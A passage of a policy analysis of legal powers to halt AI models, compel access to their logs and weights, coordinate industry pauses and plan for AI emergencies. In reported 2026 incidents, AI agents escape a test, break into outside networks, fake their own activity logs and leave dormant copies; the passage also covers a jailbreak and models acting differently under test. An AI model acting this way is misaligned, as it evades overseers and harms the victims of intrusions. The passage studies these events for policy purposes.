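NC12 covers preparation better than the American bill does. In the text from the UK Parliament, the regulations must provide for secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises. They must also set out what a data centre must do before it restarts, including reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction and try to arrange a debate in each House.

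The amendment gives operators an express right to go to the High Court only when the minister uses separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises, because an operator is suspected of breaking the regulations. The court could then cancel the measures or order compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The text requires only written notice of action already taken, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown.

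The House of Commons debated NC12 on June 16, four days after the order against Anthropic. The Bill moved to the House of Lords the next day, apparently without the amendment, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power there. According to TechRadar, he called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical national infrastructure, and stressed that ministers would use it only as a last resort. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that his proposal also covered shutting down data centres. Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

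It was unclear how far the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill applied to AI models. To find out, Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled another amendment, which would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates.

### Why the British government refused

On September 11 the Cabinet Office rejected the proposed kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). Its main reason was that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, notes that the proposal can still progress, but the refusal makes it unlikely to become law.

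Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar objection, though he started from a fear of superintelligent AI. He thinks a British off switch would do little because Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent dangerous AI from being built abroad, but a weaker one against NC12, which also concerns attacks from inside Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, gave the example of someone using a British data centre to launch cyberattacks. Switching off the attacking system would help the victims even if the same model remained available in other countries.

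The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since added a commercial reason. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. Britain depends on foreign developers for general-purpose models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The difference between Britain and the EU is fairly small, given that the EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain does not. The figures also cover regulation in general, and a developer might not mind a power that ministers could use only in a catastrophe.

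The British government is seeking a different kind of stop power that would let a minister order essential services to stop using a supplier's product. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would cover suppliers anywhere in the world. The minister would normally have to consult the service and the supplier and give reasons, but could skip both steps if national security required it. The minister could also order the recipient to keep the direction secret.

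This power would disconnect a British electricity company from a model without stopping the model. That may suit a country whose AI mostly comes from abroad, because the direction goes to a British company that has to obey it. But it would not protect that company from an attacker using the same model. Parliament would first have to approve regulations identifying who could receive such directions, although the amendments provide for a quicker procedure in urgent cases. In October, the government tabled a further power to inspect and test AI companies.

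### The case for a dedicated power

A dedicated law could specify who may stop a model and on what evidence. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that the June dispute confirmed that Washington can shut a model down but left the conditions for turning it back on unknown. Companies that expect a sudden recall may become less willing to tell the government about weaknesses, and customers may hesitate to build on American models. Maldonado wants written notice, a set time to fix the problem, an appeal, and milder steps before a full shutdown.

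The Kill Switch Act would provide only some of this. The order would have to be proportionate and the company could appeal it, but the company would have no right to respond or fix the problem first. More importantly, the bill would not change export law. A jailbreak like the one in June would probably not count as a covered incident, so officials facing another one could still send the same kind of letter. To get the clarity Maldonado wants, Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls as a stop order.

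The other main benefit is preparation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. Anthropic cut off its customers in an evening without such a law, but that is easy for a company that hosts its own model. OpenAI had more trouble with its internal work after the July break-in, and at first missed one version of the research model. A company that had rehearsed would be more likely to have a complete list of what to switch off. The American bill does not require rehearsals, so Congress would do well to copy that requirement from NC12.

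The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is evidence that voters support making companies build an off switch, but it is less clear that they would want a cabinet secretary to decide when to use it.

### The case against it

Attackers might try to use the off switch themselves. In the Commons debate that included NC12, one MP said Norway and Denmark had realised that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled their public transport networks (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A hostile state that gained control of an off switch for a widely used AI model could cause similar disruption.

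The American bill limits this danger because the government would order the company's staff to shut a model down rather than do it directly. A company that hosts a model can already switch it off. Attackers could still forge an order, which is a reason for the secure channels that NC12 requires. The objection applies more strongly to NC12's equipment in data centres, because a single building may also host systems unrelated to AI.

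A government could also use the power to punish a company it disliked. The Kill Switch Act would let one cabinet member both decide that an incident has happened and hear the first appeal. Supporters can fairly reply that officials already have a cruder tool in export law, with less court review. But the bill would leave that tool in place, so a hostile administration could choose whichever law suited it.

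The objection that one country can do little is weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. An American order to one of them could cut off customers worldwide, as the June order did. But such an order would not stop foreign developers or recall weights that people have already downloaded. Maldonado therefore proposes that officials must first show that the dangerous capability is not already available in an open-weight or foreign model. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to check the capabilities of those models before taking Fable 5 offline.

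## Compelled access to models, weights and records

Before officials can show that a model is unusually dangerous, they have to test it, or at least see its developer's own tests. Compelled access is a legal duty to let them do so. "Access" can mean several things:

- documents and records, including safety tests and the logs of what a model has done
- testing, in which officials send prompts through an API and study the answers
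- inspection of the model's weights and the computers that run it
- supply, in which a company has to provide its model or computing power for the government's own use

API access would probably have been enough to check Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 in June. It would have revealed little about the July escape, because the evidence of what the agents had done was in logs. Experts with the weights can retrain a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards, or study its internal activity, but this work usually takes too long for an emergency. An order to supply a model gives officials no information about an incident, though a government under attack might want the model for its own defence.

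### How the European Commission gets access

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask providers for the technical documentation the Act requires them to keep, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to include logs.

Article 92 covers the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. Before it gets access, several things have to happen:

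1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It doesn't need the Board's agreement.
2. If the purpose is to check compliance, the AI Office must already have gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. An investigation of systemic risk can skip this step.
3. The Commission adopts a decision that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a time limit, and warns of the fines for refusing. The decision must also specify the technical means of access.
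4. The provider opens the model to the Commission within the time limit.

The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request, but it can leave this out.

None of these steps has a minimum duration. A well-prepared Commission could consult the Board in the morning, sign a decision drafted months earlier, and demand API access by the evening. A first attempt would more likely take days or weeks, because officials would have to work out what access they needed and justify it in writing. The July attack spread within hours, so Article 92 is better suited to finding out what happened, or to checking a model that is still on sale, than to containing an attack.

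Finding the right experts could also cause delay. The Commission normally chooses outside evaluators through a public call, but it can directly appoint members of its scientific panel, which is the obvious route in a crisis. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it could count against the people who know a new model best, because they are often the ones its developer hired to test it.

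### The same access as employees

Article 2 of the implementing regulation that contains the Commission's interim measures also allows the European Commission to ask for a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. For example, an evaluator could pause a model mid-task and remove a clue that it is being tested, to see whether its behaviour changes.

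The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand weights just because the list mentions them. The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the model's responses, which would stop a provider from granting access but making the model too slow to test thoroughly.

The Commission may also require the provider to turn off any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass them without making it safer. But companies also use logs to detect intruders. If someone stole an evaluator's login details while logging was off, they could copy the model's weights and leave few traces. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own record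 instead. During an incident, it would be safer to leave logging on, or to send the logs to an independent party that keeps them from the provider's staff.

Article 92, like the Commission's power to restrict a model, generally doesn't cover models that have never been on the market, so OpenAI could have argued in July that the article didn't apply to its research model. The Commission could still have asked for information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and took part in the attack, and some of the same logs might have covered both models.

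If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it, but with the same delays as any other fine under the Act. Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials enter a building and take records, as they can in competition cases. The AI Office's newer powers over products that companies build on their own models probably include unannounced inspections, because national product regulators have them. Those powers might help in an incident involving ChatGPT, but not in one involving a model that isn't part of any product.

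### The Defense Production Act

The closest American equivalent is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry in the interests of "national defense". Congress has gradually widened that term to include many civilian emergencies. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of laws that could apply to AI, ranks the DPA first for likely usefulness. Congress has to renew the act periodically. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so any use today depends on a later extension still being in force.

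Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including by inspecting records, premises and other property. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department. Using it doesn't require a declared emergency, but the information must serve the act's purposes. A demand for logs of an AI attack on critical infrastructure would probably qualify, but a general demand to know what a laboratory is building would be harder to justify.

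Commerce has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. LawAI notes that Commerce last surveyed the AI sector this way in 1994. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went much further, requiring developers of powerful models to report continually on training, ownership and protection of weights, and red-teaming results. Commerce said in January 2024 that companies had to start reporting, but published few details. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

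Critics of Biden's order said that the act concerns production and does not authorise restrictions, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considers both objections legally dubious but finds the order's indefinite reporting requirement unusual, since earlier surveys collected information only once. A request for one model's logs after one incident would be easier to defend than the order because it would be narrow and temporary.

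Title I of the act lets the government issue priority orders. It can give a contract a "rating", and the supplier must then fill that contract before any unrated order. Officials used such orders during the pandemic to obtain masks and ventilators. In an AI crisis, priority orders could move a victim's defensive work to the front of the queue at a cloud provider. Under the regulations, a company may have as little as six hours to accept or reject an order in some emergencies.

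An order for an AI model is simple if the company already sells that model. If the model is unreleased, the company could cite a rule that lets suppliers reject orders for items they do not supply. It could also cite this rule if officials order a model with its safeguards removed, by saying that this is a different product from the one it sells.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if Anthropic refused to let it use the company's model Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation, so no court has decided whether a priority order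 under the DPA can override a developer's terms of use.

The episode is a reason for caution about supply orders. Unlike an order for logs, a supply order could let a government have a model's safeguards removed by calling it emergency access, which might make the public less safe.

The government could also use Title I of the Defense Production Act to halt a model indirectly, though this would stretch a law meant to increase production. LawAI discusses ordering a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or allocating scarce chips only to developers that meet certain conditions. It says this would be more aggressive than any past use of the law, and no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

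### Subpoenas and voluntary access

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. Many federal agencies can issue one without asking a judge, but if the recipient refuses, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it. Enforcement can take weeks or months when the recipient objects to the scope of the demand.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry may eventually show whether a company misled its customers, but it is too slow to help contain an escaped model.

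Most of the US government's access to new models is voluntary. President Trump's June executive order called for a framework, still unpublished, under which developers can give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, as Conner describes in Lawfare. But after the export order against Anthropic, a developer may doubt that it can safely decline.

Voluntary access could still save a lot of time in an emergency. If government researchers had tested a model two weeks before its release, they would already have working accounts, a record of its normal behaviour and the phone numbers of its engineers. They could check a reported jailbreak the same day. But access under the framework is based on a model's release, so it would not naturally cover a model like the one that did most of the damage in July.

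Section 708 of the DPA, a little-noticed provision, might help here. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree on a pause. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to compare evidence in July, though there is no sign that antitrust law slowed them down.

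### Britain's October clause

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-known government testing bodies, but it cannot compel a developer to cooperate. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. They warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

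The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on October 12 that ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. It also said that the institute was testing the latest models after work with developers and the US government, which suggests that British access may depend partly on US cooperation.

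A week later the government tabled a new clause. Its stated aim is to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. As Smith describes it, the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. These powers would cover documents and at least some testing, but it is less clear that they would cover weights.

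Smith argues that the clause would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, because a developer could count as a "critical supplier" and come within the bill if a British energy company or data centre uses its model. Developers of open-weight models could be included even if they have never signed a contract with the British company.

Enforcement is harder abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and British customers to lose, so they would probably comply with a reasonable request. A Chinese developer that only publishes weights might ignore it.

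Smith objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and that the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. The objection about timing seems fair, since Parliament had about a week to consider the clause before the main debate. How broad the powers are will depend largely on secondary legislation, which is to follow consultation with industry. Even if the bill passes, ministers will not be able to use the clause in an emergency until that legislation is in place.

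### The logs of an unreleased model, tonight

Suppose a hospital group discovers at 7 p.m. that an AI agent is moving through its network. The traces lead to a developer's research model, which nobody outside the developer has used. Officials ask the developer for the model's logs to find out which systems the agent has entered and which passwords it has. The developer replies that its own engineers are dealing with the problem and that the logs contain trade secrets.

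| Route | Could it reach the logs tonight? | If the company still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 91 and 92 | Unlikely, because the model was never on the market | A fine, much later |
| US, DPA section 705 | Possibly, if Commerce acts at once and links the request to national defence | A court order, or prosecution for wilful refusal |
| US, ordinary agency subpoena | Unlikely | A court order |
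| US, criminal search warrant | Yes, if a judge finds probable cause | Agents can enter and seize the records |
| UK, October clause | No, because it is not in force | Sanctions, once the rules exist |

The best option in the United States is therefore an ordinary police power, the search warrant. Breaking into a hospital's computers is normally a crime, so the FBI could search the developer's offices, even if it did not suspect the developer, as long as there was probable cause to think that evidence of the crime was there. A federal judge can approve the warrant by telephone. Agents normally have to search between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., but the judge can allow a night search for good cause.

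A warrant would be weakest in a clear case of loss of control, because computer crime laws generally require intent. In this case, perhaps no human intended the break-in. That would hardly matter early in the evening, when nobody would know whether a person was directing the agent. But if the company quickly proved that the model had acted by itself, officials would find it harder to show that a crime had taken place.

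In Britain, ministers might do better to seek records from the victim of an incident. A minister told MPs in February that the bill's national security directions could apply to regulated bodies regardless of which actor caused the threat (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). Once in force, such a direction might require a hospital or data centre to secure its own records. The victim's records would provide only part of the evidence, but in July Hugging Face's records included the name of an OpenAI server.

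Even after a successful search, officials might have millions of lines of records and nobody who could interpret them by morning. They should first ask for a short list: the outside addresses the agent contacted, the login details it obtained, and whether it is still running. A company can produce that list in an hour, and it reveals little about how the model works. Since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, the list should come from network records that the agent could not alter. Officials should also demand that the company preserve everything else.

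### Protecting what the authority sees

The company's objection about trade secrets has some merit. Logs can reveal how a developer trains and tests its models, and logs of a public chatbot also contain customers' private conversations. Weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who steals them has the whole model. Every copy a government holds is another target for foreign intelligence services, and a government office may protect it less well than the developer does.

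The existing safeguards mostly concern confidentiality. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act limits authorities to the data they strictly need and requires them to protect it and delete it afterwards. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts, and the Commission must check experts' security arrangements before appointing them. A provider can object that an expert is not independent, but the objection doesn't automatically stop the evaluation. The regulation's article on business secrets covers only material that the Commission obtains for proceedings that could lead to a fine, so a provider evaluated before such proceedings begin has to rely on Article 78.

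American law makes it a crime for officials to wrongly disclose confidential information obtained under section 705, although the president can decide that national defence requires its release. According to Telecompaper, Britain proposes to limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An incident that affects a hospital in Japan or Brazil might require sharing beyond this group.

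Punishing a breach of confidentiality doesn't undo a leak, so it is safer for officials to work with weights on the developer's premises, using its computers, and take away only their results. Article 2 of the EU regulation permits this because it provides for access to the weights without requiring a copy. Working on site makes it easier for the developer to interfere, so officials would need their own technical staff in the room. The SAFE AI Act proposes stationing evaluators inside laboratories, so they would already be on site.

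In most emergencies, officials could do without the weights. They could use logs to find out what a model had done, and test through the API whether a reported flaw was real. The case for demanding weights is strongest when the developer is about to publish them, because officials may need to know how easily someone could train away the safeguards. Confidentiality is also a weak objection then, since the weights will soon be public if the developer goes ahead.

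## What a stop order cannot reach and what it can break

An authority with a valid power to stop a model and good evidence for using it may still fail, because copies are running where its order has no force. An order that does work may cut off a hospital that relies on the model.

### Where the copies are

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in an evening because it controlled access to both. Many developers also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run copies in their own data centres. A developer can usually withdraw a model from these services, but each cloud company has to act, and somebody has to know where every copy is. In July, OpenAI was slow to find the last running version of its research model even inside its own company. If developers kept a current list of where each model runs and whom to call at night, they would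 remove most of the delay among companies willing to cooperate.

Borders are harder to deal with. An American order binds an American developer wherever its servers are, but an Italian or British order usually covers only people in that country. The developer can block users there by location, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, but anyone can get around the block with a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from elsewhere. A national order therefore protects ordinary users from a faulty model much better than it protects anyone from an attacker who uses the model.

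Gruetzemacher thinks containing a model that has spread across borders requires states either to coordinate or to violate another state's sovereignty. Governments could agree in advance to enforce each other's orders for a few days while they examine the evidence. This might work among allies, but not if a copy is in a country that wants to keep it running. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system that resists control could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once restrictions ease, so officials would have to check for copies before lifting an order.

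An order to the developer has almost no effect on weights people have already downloaded, and some open models have few safeguards. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### How long a stop order keeps a capability scarce

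Even a perfectly enforced order against a closed model helps only until an open model can do the same things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, the gap was closer to seven months. Through most of 2025 it had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

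How far open models lag depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers of open models tune them to the public tests.

The October estimate, applied to June, suggests that an open model with Fable 5's hacking ability would appear between about December 2026 and January 2027. A permanent ban would by now be losing much of its value. The actual shutdown lasted nineteen days, about a tenth of the estimated wait for such a model. However, AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. The calculation also holds only if no other company sells a comparable closed model,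 since an order against a single developer would not then keep that hacking ability scarce.

Uren (2026) argues in a Lawfare newsletter that progress in open-weight models makes the debate over restricting Mythos "moot". That seems too strong, since the half-year gap between closed and open-weight models is long enough to repair a lot of software. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. But defenders can only do this if the stop order lets them keep using the model.

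They would also have to deliver repairs faster. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each cost roughly $1,000. An order that cuts off the public but exempts vetted defenders would make the best use of the time, though it wouldn't help with old devices that nobody updates.

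### Who lost access in June

The June order initially had no such exemption in practice. Anthropic cut off everyone, including security teams that used the models to look for flaws in their own systems. The more than 80 cybersecurity experts who wrote to Lutnick on June 14 included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and that nearly 150 people had signed it by June 16.

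They mainly argued that the order disarmed only people who obey the law. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Stamos also feared that the order would set a lasting precedent against American models that do defensive security research.

How much defenders lost is hard to judge. They still had Anthropic's older models and those of its rivals. If those models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, as Anthropic argued, defenders lost little on that kind of task. Losing Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, probably mattered more to the few organisations that had it, which may be partly why the government restored that model first.

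Rozenshtein worried about locking out Anthropic's foreign researchers, though nobody has shown that the lockout delayed the new classifier. An authority can easily avoid such a lockout by attaching to its order a licence for named staff to work on the repair. The licence would leave a small risk of an insider leaking the model, but that risk existed before the order.

The European Union responded by pressing for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence, and India used the episode to promote its own AI, according to TNW's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. In a survey by the technology company Proton, 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services, according to an ITPro article on fears of an American "kill switch" for cloud computing. The head of the British cloud company Civo, which would benefit from such a policy,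 told ITPro that Britain should buy British technology first. A domestic supplier would protect customers from a foreign order, but few countries could build a frontier model soon.

### Essential services and the earlier version

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming scans by urgency, and an order takes the model offline. If the hospital goes back to reading scans in order of arrival, some patients will wait longer than is safe. Hundreds of other hospitals may have the same problem at the same time if they use the same model.

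The most obvious remedy is to switch to an earlier version, as Anthropic's customers could in June. This works well for drafting letters, but it is less reliable when a hospital has tested and adjusted a system around one model. An older version may misread instructions or miss things that the newer one catches, so the hospital would need to have tested the replacement beforehand.

An earlier version may also share the flaw, because a way around one model's safeguards sometimes works on its predecessors. Officials would then have to stop those too. A contract with a second developer protects against this better. So does an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers, which is a dependable backup because no provider can change or withdraw it, though this also puts it beyond the reach of a stop order.

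An order could also cut off essential services a few hours later than everyone else. That would suit a jailbreak like the one in June, because a hospital's radiologists are unlikely to use the jailbreak. The delay would be dangerous if the model itself were attacking other systems, because the model could keep running at every exempted customer.

Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that society can cope with it. He is writing about measures as large as cutting off electricity, and he recommends stronger food, medicine and power supplies. The same reasoning applies to stopping a single model. A minister who knows that every hospital has recently rehearsed switching away from the model can sign the order sooner.

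### Can rival laboratories agree to pause?

An order to one company leaves its rivals free to run similar models. The companies could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements but treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning they won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement of this kind.

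Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

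The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until the problem is fixed.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in the US | Would the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Probably not, since nobody knows whether rivals will stop |
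| Each company hires the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Medium | Better, if the auditor can check compliance |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Best, if it has checks and penalties |
| A statute obliges all of them to stop | Low | Yes, within the country's jurisdiction |

The checks and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the evidence that a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

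On September 12, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies over what they called an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The lawsuit looks weak if the companies only voiced the same opinion in public, but an actual joint pause would give plaintiffs a much stronger case.

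Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal view everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His suspicion is reasonable, because the four companies would gain if rules kept newcomers out while they coordinated.

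Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance could be useful. One form is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. In 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer such requests within seven days for pandemic projects. Seven days would be fast enough for a long pause but not for the first night of an incident. Customers and states could still sue companies that had received a letter.

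Congress has considered going further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, covers the sharing of information about frontier-model risks. An amendment from Representative Latta, posted on the House Rules Committee website, also provides for the possibility of a "delay or limitation", which companies would have to report to the Attorney General and the FTC. The amendment would give companies a defence in court but would not prevent lawsuits. Neither measure appears to have become law.

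### Section 708 and its European counterparts

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, if the act is still in force, already offers a similar defence to companies that follow an approved agreement in good faith. The president, or an official with delegated power, must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials then consult the companies and help them draft a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose.

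The original 1950 version was much broader and covered any act the president requested under such an agreement, according to White & Case (2020). The current version gives companies what the Justice Department calls a "limited antitrust defense", and the department monitors how they use it. A recent agreement lets nuclear fuel companies work together to expand supply. Using the law for a pause would be unusual because a pause would reduce supply, but the government could argue that keeping a dangerous model offline serves national defence.

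The main difficulty is speed. A pandemic agreement on medical supplies had its public meeting in May 2020 and started about three months later, in August. Section 708 could therefore help in an AI emergency only if the government had already approved an agreement that set out the tests for triggering a pause and the conditions for ending it. The defence also wouldn't apply to claims under foreign law.

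European law is more open to justifications, at least in theory. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit production or technical development, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring economic or technical benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary, and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short pause to fix a shared flaw could meet the first three conditions, but might fail the fourth if all the leading developers took part.

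The European Commission can reassure companies with a comfort letter, as it did in April 2020 for makers of generic medicines that wanted to cooperate on hospital shortages. With a similar letter, companies could probably pause for a few days without the Commission acting against them, though a national court would not have to follow the letter.

In a real emergency, it would be simpler for officials to issue binding orders to every developer with a comparable model. As Felstead notes, obeying a legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy. An informal request to stop would give companies much less protection from a conspiracy claim. To issue binding orders, officials would need a statute that allows them and enough testing to know which models are comparable.

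### Warnings that arrive late

Secrecy can stop officials and companies from warning others who face the same danger. The Commerce Department addressed its June letter to one company, and a direction under the proposed British powers could forbid its recipient to mention it. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with companies. A smaller developer outside those talks might keep selling a model with a flaw that its larger rivals had already fixed.

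Some secrecy is necessary, because people could learn how to use a jailbreak from a full description of it. Officials could send every developer and allied government a short warning describing the signs of an attack, and share the method only with companies that need it to test a repair. In June, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint public warning about AI-assisted attacks, but it gave general advice, which is much easier to share than details of one company's flaw.

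The Senate bill would help with part of this problem by removing antitrust barriers. Denise Anderson of Health-ISAC, which passes threat warnings among healthcare organisations, says in a release from Senator Banks's office (2026) that this would protect hospitals. It would probably make company lawyers less cautious about sharing warnings. But the American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law, so the gain may be modest. An antitrust exemption also wouldn't release anyone from a secrecy order or declassify a government warning. A law that creates a stop order could address the problem directly by requiring the authority to warn other affected developers within a day, unless it records a reason for waiting.

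## Response plans and a crisis worked through hour by hour

An official with good evidence and the legal power to act still needs to know which engineer to call, who can check the evidence overnight and how to tell the hospitals that use the model. A response plan settles this in advance. In July, no authority appears to have been responsible for comparing Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's.

Two years earlier, in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues had asked the US government to prepare for AI emergencies. They described a hypothetical case in which employees at an AI company think a new system threatens national security but don't know whom in government to contact. They recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, written plans for specific scenarios with triggers chosen in advance, regular drills, a clear division of work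 between agencies, and auditors stationed inside AI companies.

In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues divided the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which few outsiders check, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. They therefore wanted governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control and which signs to look for. For escalation, they recommended that developers write down who must be told of a warning and rehearse the procedure, and that governments protect employees who report warnings. Containment measures have to be ready in advance because they may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

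The July incident supports the advice on escalation. OpenAI's staff investigated the June 27 alert and let the test continue, so more monitoring alone would not have been enough. A written rule requiring staff to pause a test after any unauthorised internet use might have been enough.

### China's four phases

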